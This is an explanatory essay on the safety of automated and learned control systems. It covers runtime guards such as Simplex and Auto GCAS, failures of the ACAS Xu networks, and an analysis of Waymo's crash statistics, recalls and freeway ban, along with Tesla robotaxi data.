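Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Many of these robots carry shelves around an area closed to workers. They find their position from coded markers on the floor, and central software plans their routes, so they don't have to predict what the other robots will do. A worker who has to go in, perhaps to pick up a fallen box, wears a vest that signals nearby robots to slow down or stop.

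Keeping people out of the robots' area can prevent collisions, but people outside it can still hurt themselves when they lift more boxes per hour. Reporters at Reveal found in 2020 that serious injuries were over 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others, and linked this to a faster pace of work. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran later associated the robots with about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. The two studies disagree about severe injuries, and neither separates collisions with robots from other injuries.

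In open-pit mines, driverless trucks carry rock along private roads. Mining Technology reports that the number in operation rose from 2,080 in July 2024 to 3,832 a year later, including 2,090 in China and 1,024 in Australia. It forecast close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, which now looks low. The trade journalist Charles Pitts reports that Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck in April 2026. Skillings reports that the Chinese company EACON says it has delivered over 3,000 trucks, though some may not be in use.

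Mines keep out the public, but their staff drive other vehicles on the same roads as the autonomous trucks. Those vehicles usually carry transmitters that report their position. The trucks also have sensors, and Caterpillar's *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* says they slow down or stop when they detect an obstacle. A needless stop delays work a little, and no motorist is following close behind.

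| Setting | People | Crossing traffic | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Platform doors keep them off the track at most stations | None | Removed only in tunnels |
| Closed area of a warehouse | Absent, apart from occasional entry | Central software plans every route | None |
| Open-pit mine | Trained staff only | Present, but the system tracks it | Rain, dust and mud remain |

Caterpillar (2022) claims that trucks with its system had travelled 147 million km without a lost-time injury (one that keeps somebody off work). If the count is complete and conditions don't change, the 3/n rule for failure-free trials puts the true rate below about one such injury in 49 million km. But the figure comes from the manufacturer, and with nobody in the cab there is one fewer person who could be injured. A count of injuries would also leave out accidents like the one in 2019, when two driverless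 trucks collided after heavy rain at the Jimblebar mine in Western Australia.

### Would orderly roads make clever cars unnecessary?

The 2021 essay that recommended "boring" machine learning took the idea of an orderly environment much further, arguing that the success of human-like AI would remove the need for it. According to the essay, driving is hard for software only while people do most of it. Once every car is automated, each one can follow strict rules and rely on the others to do the same, so simple control programs can replace elaborate systems for interpreting camera images. Similarly, an AI that telephones restaurants to book tables would become redundant because restaurants would take bookings directly from other software.

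The booking example is convincing, since many restaurants already take bookings online. The argument is much weaker for roads, because new cars have to share them with old ones, and the average car in the United States is more than 12 years old.

Having a few automated cars on the road would also not make driving simpler for them. Suppose 90% of cars are automated and a car meets four others at a junction. The probability that all four are automated is only 66%. Even when 99% of cars are automated, about one such junction in 25 includes a human driver. A car therefore needs its full ability to interpret what other drivers are doing until almost all human drivers are gone, and it will need to recognise pedestrians and cyclists after that.

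Changing an existing system is difficult even when one organisation controls all of it. Automating an existing metro line means upgrading the signalling, altering or replacing the trains and adding protection at the platforms. According to International Railway Journal, an operator can recover the cost within a decade if it does the work when the old equipment needs replacing anyway. A city's streets offer no comparable moment, because thousands of people own the vehicles and replace them at different times.

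Cities can still make smaller changes that work alongside existing traffic, such as separate lanes or better-designed crossings. Waymo gets some of the same benefit without construction by restricting its service to areas with streets that suit its cars.

### How a runtime guard works

When developers can't change the environment, they can limit what the controller can do in it. A runtime guard is a simpler, checked mechanism that overrides the controller when it is about to leave safe limits. The best-known design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s, and *S3A* (2012) describes its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". Engineers have used it in systems including pacemakers and aircraft electronics. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

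The guard repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after that action.
3. The switching rule lets the action through if a backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If not, the backup takes over, for example by braking.
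5. The untrusted controller gets control back once the machine is safely away from its limits.

The third step looks ahead because a crash can become unavoidable before it happens, as with the car approaching a stationary lorry. Engineers therefore distinguish safe states from recoverable ones, where the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common method of adding a margin by shrinking the set of recoverable states by the furthest the machine could move between checks.

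If the guard returns control in the fifth step as soon as the machine is recoverable again, an untrusted controller that is still directing the machine the same way will immediately trigger the backup. The machine may then switch back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out its motors. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a guard that returns control only when the machine is both safe and stable.

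Simplex's main advantage is that engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switching rule and the backup. They can retrain the learned controller, or replace it with a much larger one, without repeating that verification. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a guard. A delivery robot that triggers its backup every few seconds may be safe, but it will complete few deliveries.

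Even the backup doesn't always need to be verified in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), the guard checks the backup's plan while the machine is running. If a new plan fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. They proved that this prevents collisions in simulated groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

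### One vehicle and a wall

A cart approaching a wall is the simplest useful example. Suppose it travels at speed v, can brake at a, and has a latency of T seconds between a distance reading and the brakes taking hold. The backup is full braking, and the guard has to apply it once the distance d to the wall has fallen to the cart's stopping distance. This is the earlier formula for drivers, with latency in place of reaction time:

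d = v²/(2a) + T·v

At 2 m/s, with a latency of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the cart travels 0.6 metres before the brakes work and another 1.0 metre while braking, so the guard must act at 1.6 metres. If the monitor checks only ten times a second, another 0.1 seconds can pass before the next check, which raises the distance to 1.8 metres. At 4 m/s, the cart needs 5.2 metres, not counting the time between checks.

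The formula doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, but it relies on several measurements and assumptions. The table shows what happens if the guard acts at 1.6 metres and one of them is wrong.

| What is wrong | Speed at which the cart hits the wall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It stops just short of contact |
| The distance sensor reads 0.3 metres too far | 1.1 m/s |
| The controller accelerates at 1 m/s² until the brakes work | 1.2 m/s |
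| The floor is slippery, so braking is only 1 m/s² | 1.4 m/s |

The acceleration is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the formula assumes the cart's speed stays constant until the brakes work. An untrusted controller might output full power at the worst moment, so the guard must act at about 2.0 metres. Engineers can make the guard safe against all three problems by assuming the worst value of each, but the cart will then stop further from the wall even when the actual values are better.

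### Control barrier functions

Simplex does nothing until the last moment and then applies the backup in full. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a formula, h, that gives the machine's remaining safety margin. It is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The guard allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, so it never falls below zero. Among the allowed commands, the guard picks the one closest to what the untrusted controller wanted.

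For the cart, ignoring latency, the margin is the distance left over after braking, h = d − v²/(2a). If u is the cart's acceleration, the condition becomes

u ≤ a·(α·h/v − 1)

The table uses the same speed and brakes as before, with α set to 1 per second.

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 (the cart may hold its speed) |
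| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the controller is already braking at 1.5 m/s² when the cart is 2 metres away, the guard does not intervene. With a larger α, the guard would intervene later and brake harder.

The same condition works for a drone near a building or an arm near a worker if engineers can find a suitable h, which is usually the hard part. Distance alone can't serve as the cart's margin, because a command changes the speed first and the distance only later. The machine must also have an allowed command in every safe state, and Hobbs and colleagues note that this is difficult to prove for complicated machines. Engineers can instead simulate the backup's path while the machine is running, but this takes more computing and is only as accurate as the simulation.

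### Google's cooling systems

Cooling is a very forgiving feedback loop. In 2018, Google described a learned system that directly controlled the cooling of its data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discarded any combination outside the operators' safety limits and sent the best remaining one to the data centre, where the conventional control system checked it again. If the learned system failed or its predictions were too uncertain, conventional rules took over.

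Google reported energy savings of 12% at first and about 30% after nine months, as the system gathered more data. In 2022, Luo and colleagues from Google and DeepMind reported that a similar approach saved about 9% and 13% in tests at two other facilities. These are the companies' own measurements, and savings depend on how good the previous controls were.

The temperature of a large building changes slowly, so one bad setting has little effect before the next reading, and a delay that would make a robot arm oscillate hardly matters. The guard can also switch to the old control system, which had cooled the building adequately for years, and doing so loses only the savings. Few real-time tasks have a backup that has already been proven in use.

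### The Air Force's ground-collision system

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. Then a runtime guard called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

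The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts as a guard on an untrusted human controller, the pilot. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up now, and intervenes when that path, plus a safety margin, would meet the ground on a digital terrain map. On the F-16 it has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. Engineers could test this manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and pilots already learn it.

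According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and one said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on these tests, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds were left, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

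The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It says flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those. The laboratory helped develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out any times the system should have acted and didn't. But other forces apparently find the record convincing. The US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, and Taiwan expects to have it on all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028.

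Lawmakers in Taiwan pressed the air force to install Auto GCAS faster after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, but the system might not have helped. The air force told lawmakers that a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). A former instructor pilot points out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) that the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and can't work if that computer has failed.

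### ACAS Xu: when the guard itself is a neural network

The ACAS Xu system tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table. The table was too large to be practical, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. Each network outputs one of five instructions: turn weakly left, strongly left, weakly right or strongly right, or do nothing.

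This made ACAS Xu a popular test for methods that prove properties of neural networks. Most of the proofs covered a single output, such as showing that the network always commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether the aircraft would avoid each other over a whole encounter, with new advice every second.

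They worked backwards from every possible near-collision, which they defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and ran the networks to see whether their advice would have led there. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were over 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They then replayed, without the rounding, any collisions they found.

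The networks faced an easy version of the problem, with perfect sensors, a drone that turned immediately and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. Even so, the method usually found a collision within a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's way when the networks turned it back into that aircraft's path.

The rounded version was provably safe when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 metres per second). That is around the speed of sound, so the proof doesn't cover the speeds at which most drones fly. At 964 feet per second, Bak and Tran found another collision.

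Random testing was much worse at finding these failures. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the altitude difference was changing, only about one batch in 14 contained any. In none of the simulated collisions was the drone flying faster than 452 feet per second. A developer who ran a single batch with a changing altitude difference would probably have seen no failures.

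These results show that correct answers to individual questions don't guarantee a safe feedback loop. If a guard contains a learned component, engineers have to check the guard and the machine together. The networks were an early prototype, so the results can't be used to judge the safety of the systems that aircraft use now. They also don't show how often such collisions would happen, because Bak and Tran chose speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range.

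### What a guard can't do

A guard needs correct information. MCAS, a protective function on the 737 MAX, pushed an otherwise sound aircraft into the sea because of one faulty sensor. Auto GCAS reduces this risk by monitoring the systems it depends on and staying off if one of them fails. That is sensible when a pilot is flying the aircraft, but a machine without a pilot would be left unprotected during the failure.

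*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the guard, meaning the backup and the switching rule, works correctly in every control cycle. If the guard shares a computer with the learned controller, one crash can stop both. *S3A* therefore puts the guard on a separate chip.

The machine must also have a safe state it can reach. The cart can always stop before the wall if the guard acts early enough, but a car on a motorway may have no safe state within reach. Other road users can also move into the car's path. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* handles moving opponents by calculating everywhere each vehicle could go in the near future and switching to the backup if those areas overlap. On a crowded street, these areas nearly always overlap unless the guard's calculation assumes that people will behave reasonably, which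 the guard cannot verify.

Finally, a guard enforces only the rules somebody specified. One that keeps a warehouse robot away from walls won't stop it dropping a box on someone's foot. Adding a rule for each danger helps, but the rules can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If separate guards handle the two problems, the aircraft may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. That is probably the right choice, but somebody has to make it in advance.

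### What standards ask of learned components

In commercial aviation, the usual limit for the most serious failures is one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this limit through testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Standards bodies therefore rely on other kinds of evidence.

One approach is to require a guard. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes how a developer can use a function that nobody has fully verified, provided that verified monitors and recovery functions keep it within limits. Its first version followed the Simplex design, and a later version also allows other kinds of filter.

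The European Union Aviation Safety Agency instead looks at how developers build the learned component. Its November 2025 proposal would require them to define the operating domain, show that their data represent it and measure how well the model performs on cases not used in training. The proposal starts with systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more independent ones for later.

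For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, calls for much the same evidence from manufacturers about data and testing, and for monitoring once the cars are on the road. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the automated driving system as a whole. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a maximum error rate for a learned component. The UN regulation on automated driving that governments drafted for adoption in 2026 would legally require a documented safety case in countries that apply it.

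These documents leave it to the manufacturer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A runtime guard can be part of that argument, but the manufacturer must then specify the safe state the guard would bring the car to and show that the car could reach it from the middle lane of a motorway with a sensor not working.

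## Driverless cars: the largest test so far

Driverless taxis carry passengers through American cities every day, so we can now use crash records to test the claim that driving is too complex for learned systems. The claim looked stronger a few years ago. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance (2022) asked why language and image models had improved so fast while Google's self-driving project still had no large-scale service after thirteen years. Vance answered that researchers judge most models by their average performance, whereas a car has to match human drivers in the worst cases.

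The argument uses a rough calculation. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. The best models for reading handwritten digits misread about one image in 1,000, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reduced a text generator's failures to about three in 100,000. By this count, human drivers were hundreds of thousands of times more reliable than Redwood's system.

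A comment under the post objects that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. They make many more decisions, and the next decision can correct most of the wrong ones. If each decision is only 99% reliable, but a death requires five wrong decisions in a row and the errors are independent, a death happens once in 10 billion decisions, which is Vance's figure.

But errors often persist. If each wrong decision has a 90% chance of leading to another, because the driver is looking at a phone or the software has misidentified a lorry, two thirds of mistakes last at least five decisions. The driver can then begin a mistake only about 1.5 times in 10 billion decisions, so Vance's demanding standard applies again. The objection therefore holds for a car drifting in its lane, but not for one that keeps misjudging the same object, as Uber's car did in Tempe.

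### How much driving proves that a car is safe

Deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive a great many miles to show that it causes fewer of them. By the 3/n rule for failure-free trials, it has to drive 300 million miles without a death to show a rate below one per 100 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would have needed about twelve and a half years to drive that far. The national rate has since varied between about 1.1 and 1.4, so the requirement has been between about 215 and 275 million miles.

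Waymo's fleet is now larger than that. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But that distance would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. After about 580 million miles, a fleet whose true death rate was 80% below the human rate would have a better than 80% chance of showing that it was safer.

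By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo could hardly have prevented that death, but a count that ignores fault includes it. With one death in n miles, the upper limit on the death rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average.

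Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone. It instead offers a simulation based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo did the research itself, and simulated road users may not respond as real ones would.

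### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes happen often enough to compare. The table covers Waymo's 271 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The second column is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences Waymo published.

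| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

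Three serious crashes is a small number, but luck is very unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% range for a count of three extends up to about 9, and a true average of 9 would still be 85% below the benchmark.

The improvement is smallest in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. These include crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind, which careful driving by the Waymo does less to prevent.

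Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about one every 90 million miles. At Vance's 100 decisions per mile, that is one serious crash per 9 billion decisions, compared with one per 470 million or so for human drivers in the same areas. Learned systems classify images far less accurately than that. The commenter was therefore largely right, because a car can have so few serious crashes only if most of its mistakes do no harm or get corrected.

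### Where the human benchmark comes from

A crash rate means little without a fair human rate to set against it, and crash data for people and for driverless cars differ in several ways. Companies have to report even a slight scrape involving a driverless car, while human drivers often don't call the police. Waymo builds its comparison as follows:

1. It takes police crash records and estimates of total mileage from the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Freeways are not part of the comparison.
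2. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes themselves. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by everybody's mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
3. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them never reach the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
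4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes.
5. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo and those in which the Waymo was legally parked.

The benchmark varies greatly by city. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in both.

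Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

### How far to trust the comparison

The most obvious objection is that Waymo analyses its own safety. However, it publishes the report number of every crash it counts, so other people can repeat the calculation, and it has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Carol Flannagan, a transport safety researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks the consistency between cities supports the conclusions, though Waymo published her comment. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Claims are a useful second measure because they don't depend on whether somebody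 called the police, but the comparison isn't independent because Waymo took part in it.

In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data without Waymo's involvement and found that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because there were more cars. The analysis supports Waymo's account of the trend but doesn't compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. A full reanalysis by researchers with no ties to the company would be better evidence than any of this.

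Raw crash counts are worse evidence. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes reported in California that year up to 19 November. The count doesn't include any company's mileage, so it can't show whether Waymo crashes more often per mile than the others.

Waymo also chooses where it drives. The benchmark comes from the same five areas, so the choice doesn't bias the comparison there, but the result covers only those areas, none of which gets much snow. Waymo can also stop driving when conditions are bad. In May 2026, it paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. If people keep driving in the worst conditions and Waymo doesn't, its cars face easier conditions on average. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day either, and human crash rates are higher late at night.

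The average human driver may be too weak a benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Replacing all human drivers would bring the whole benefit, but a robotaxi often replaces a taxi with a sober driver. Waymo says there are no public data good enough to compare it with taxi drivers. The Swiss Re study did compare it with people in recent cars, and the gap was only slightly smaller, with Waymo having 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

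Waymo's cars are empty between passengers, which must lower the injury figures somewhat because there is nobody inside to injure. But airbags open whether or not anybody is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

These objections could reduce the estimated benefit, but together they would have to change the estimate by a factor of five or more to eliminate it. The comparison is strong evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the surface streets it uses, but it is not evidence about freeways, snow or other companies' cars.

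### What remote assistance contributes

People still help Waymo's cars from a distance. When the software can't interpret a scene, the car can send a question to a remote assistant, who provides information or advice. Waymo says this has been part of the design from the beginning and has helped it expand safely.

The crash figures therefore measure the cars and the assistants together. That is the right measure for a pedestrian, since the two always work together, but it doesn't show whether software alone can drive, because a crash rate can't show how often the cars need help. Assistants can't explain good performance in sudden conflicts, however, such as those at junctions, where Waymo has its largest advantage. Nobody in another state can answer a question in the second or so before a collision.

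Remote help can also introduce errors. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a school bus that stopped in Austin one morning in January 2026 to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

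Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so human drivers did no better in this case. But the car had already done the difficult part by detecting the bus and stopping, and it had all the time it needed. Unlike Avride's safety monitors, the assistant didn't have to act quickly to prevent a collision, but still gave the wrong answer.

### School buses

Waymo was already trying to fix how its cars behaved around school buses. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. NHTSA (2025) noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and said similar incidents had probably already happened.

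Waymo found a cause that month. Its cars are programmed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and moved the car on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature for getting out of the way had existed before that release without causing this problem. The problem arose from combining two parts that each had a sensible purpose, which is what Perrow meant by interactive complexity.

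Waymo knew of 12 police citations resulting from this fault, and no collisions. It finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December. In the United States, such a recall is a legal record of a safety defect, and the cars can usually receive the fix wirelessly.

The problem continued after the update, as the Austin incident showed. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced a new inquiry on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the known incidents had happened after the remedy. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. School was in session for several of those months, so later changes may have worked,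 but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's freeway service had a similar history. The dates below come mainly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

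| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo begins freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active roadworks |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
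| 25 June | Cars with new software begin returning to freeways |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents involve closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

In May, the software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it entered a construction zone with signs and lights all around, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

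The June software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow down when uncertain. Waymo also changed its procedures to keep cars away from planned closures and let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. But on 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

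California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, concluded that Waymo's freeway driving was "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban applies until the company shows that its cars can respond correctly to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then suspended its driverless freeway service in other states, but continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

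Waymo's two recalls of 19 November cover its whole fleet, which is 4,488 cars according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, so it was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

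The other recall followed a collision on 8 May. An officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. Something then blocked the car's view of the officer, and the car started moving again. A human driver would assume the instruction still applied. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, six months after the collision.

Flooding had led to another recall in May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down, but might not stop. The sensors could detect the water, but the software responded to it wrongly.

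### How a low crash rate and repeated failures can both be true

The crash figures can be accurate and these failures can still matter, though some people cite the figures to dismiss the failures and others cite the failures to dispute the figures.

Rare errors look common in a fleet because it drives so many miles. If a mistake happens once in 10 million miles, someone who drives 800,000 miles in a lifetime has about an 8% chance of ever making it. A fleet covering 4 million miles a week makes it every two and a half weeks on average, often in front of a camera. Human drivers make strange mistakes too, but people don't attribute them all to a single driver, as they do with a fleet's.

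An average can also hide a dangerous situation if the cars seldom encounter it. Suppose Waymo's cars had spent one mile in 10,000 near roadworks, and had been 100 times as likely as the average human driver to cause a serious injury there. Over 271 million miles, that would have added about half a serious crash to the three that happened. The overall reduction would have fallen only from 95% to 94%, even though workers at those sites would have been in serious danger. The real figures may be nothing like this, but the crash rate can't rule out such a danger. The published comparison also leaves out freeways, where the worst of these incidents took place.

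Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents in its latest recall involved a collision or an injury. This is weak evidence of safety, because with only 11 incidents, the true chance of a collision in each could still be as high as about one in four. California's decision therefore makes sense. Regulators don't have to wait for a car to hit a road worker before they treat repeated entries into roadworks as dangerous.

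Cars with the same software also make the same mistakes. If one human driver misreads a line of cones, the next will probably read it correctly. When seven Waymos entered roadworks on the same day, their errors were not independent. Similarly, a software release in August 2025 introduced a new fault across a whole fleet that could make cars pass school buses illegally. Shared software also lets a successful correction reach every car, usually within weeks. But the school-bus and freeway recalls show that a company can install a correction everywhere before it knows whether it works.

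Some crashes happen even when the car follows every rule. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, noting that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver would slow down a lot in such a place, so the investigators need to know both how fast the car was going before the child appeared and how hard it braked afterwards.

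### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's driverless service is much smaller, and the public data are harder to use. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 crash reports for Tesla robotaxis in the federal database of automated driving. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph, and none happened on a highway. The highest speed was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), citing the news site Electrek.

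In October 2026, Tesla claimed that it had driven more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January without an injury. If that is true, the 3/n rule puts its true rate below about one injury crash per million miles. In Austin, the human benchmark used for Waymo is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 0.52. If Tesla's miles were like Waymo's in Austin, human drivers would have had about ten injury crashes over that distance and Waymo fewer than two. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have a 20% chance of having none, so Tesla's result is consistent with a service safer than human drivers but can't show whether it is better or worse than Waymo.

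The assumption that the miles are similar is doubtful, since Tesla's robotaxis keep to limited areas and low speeds. Tesla's figure of 3.11 million miles also leaves out all miles with a safety monitor in the car, while the 43 reports include at least one crash with a monitor on board. Dividing the crashes by those miles would therefore give the wrong rate.

In September 2026, Tesla began using the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, for commercial rides in Austin. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A passenger can't take over without controls, so the car has to reach a safe state by itself or with remote help.

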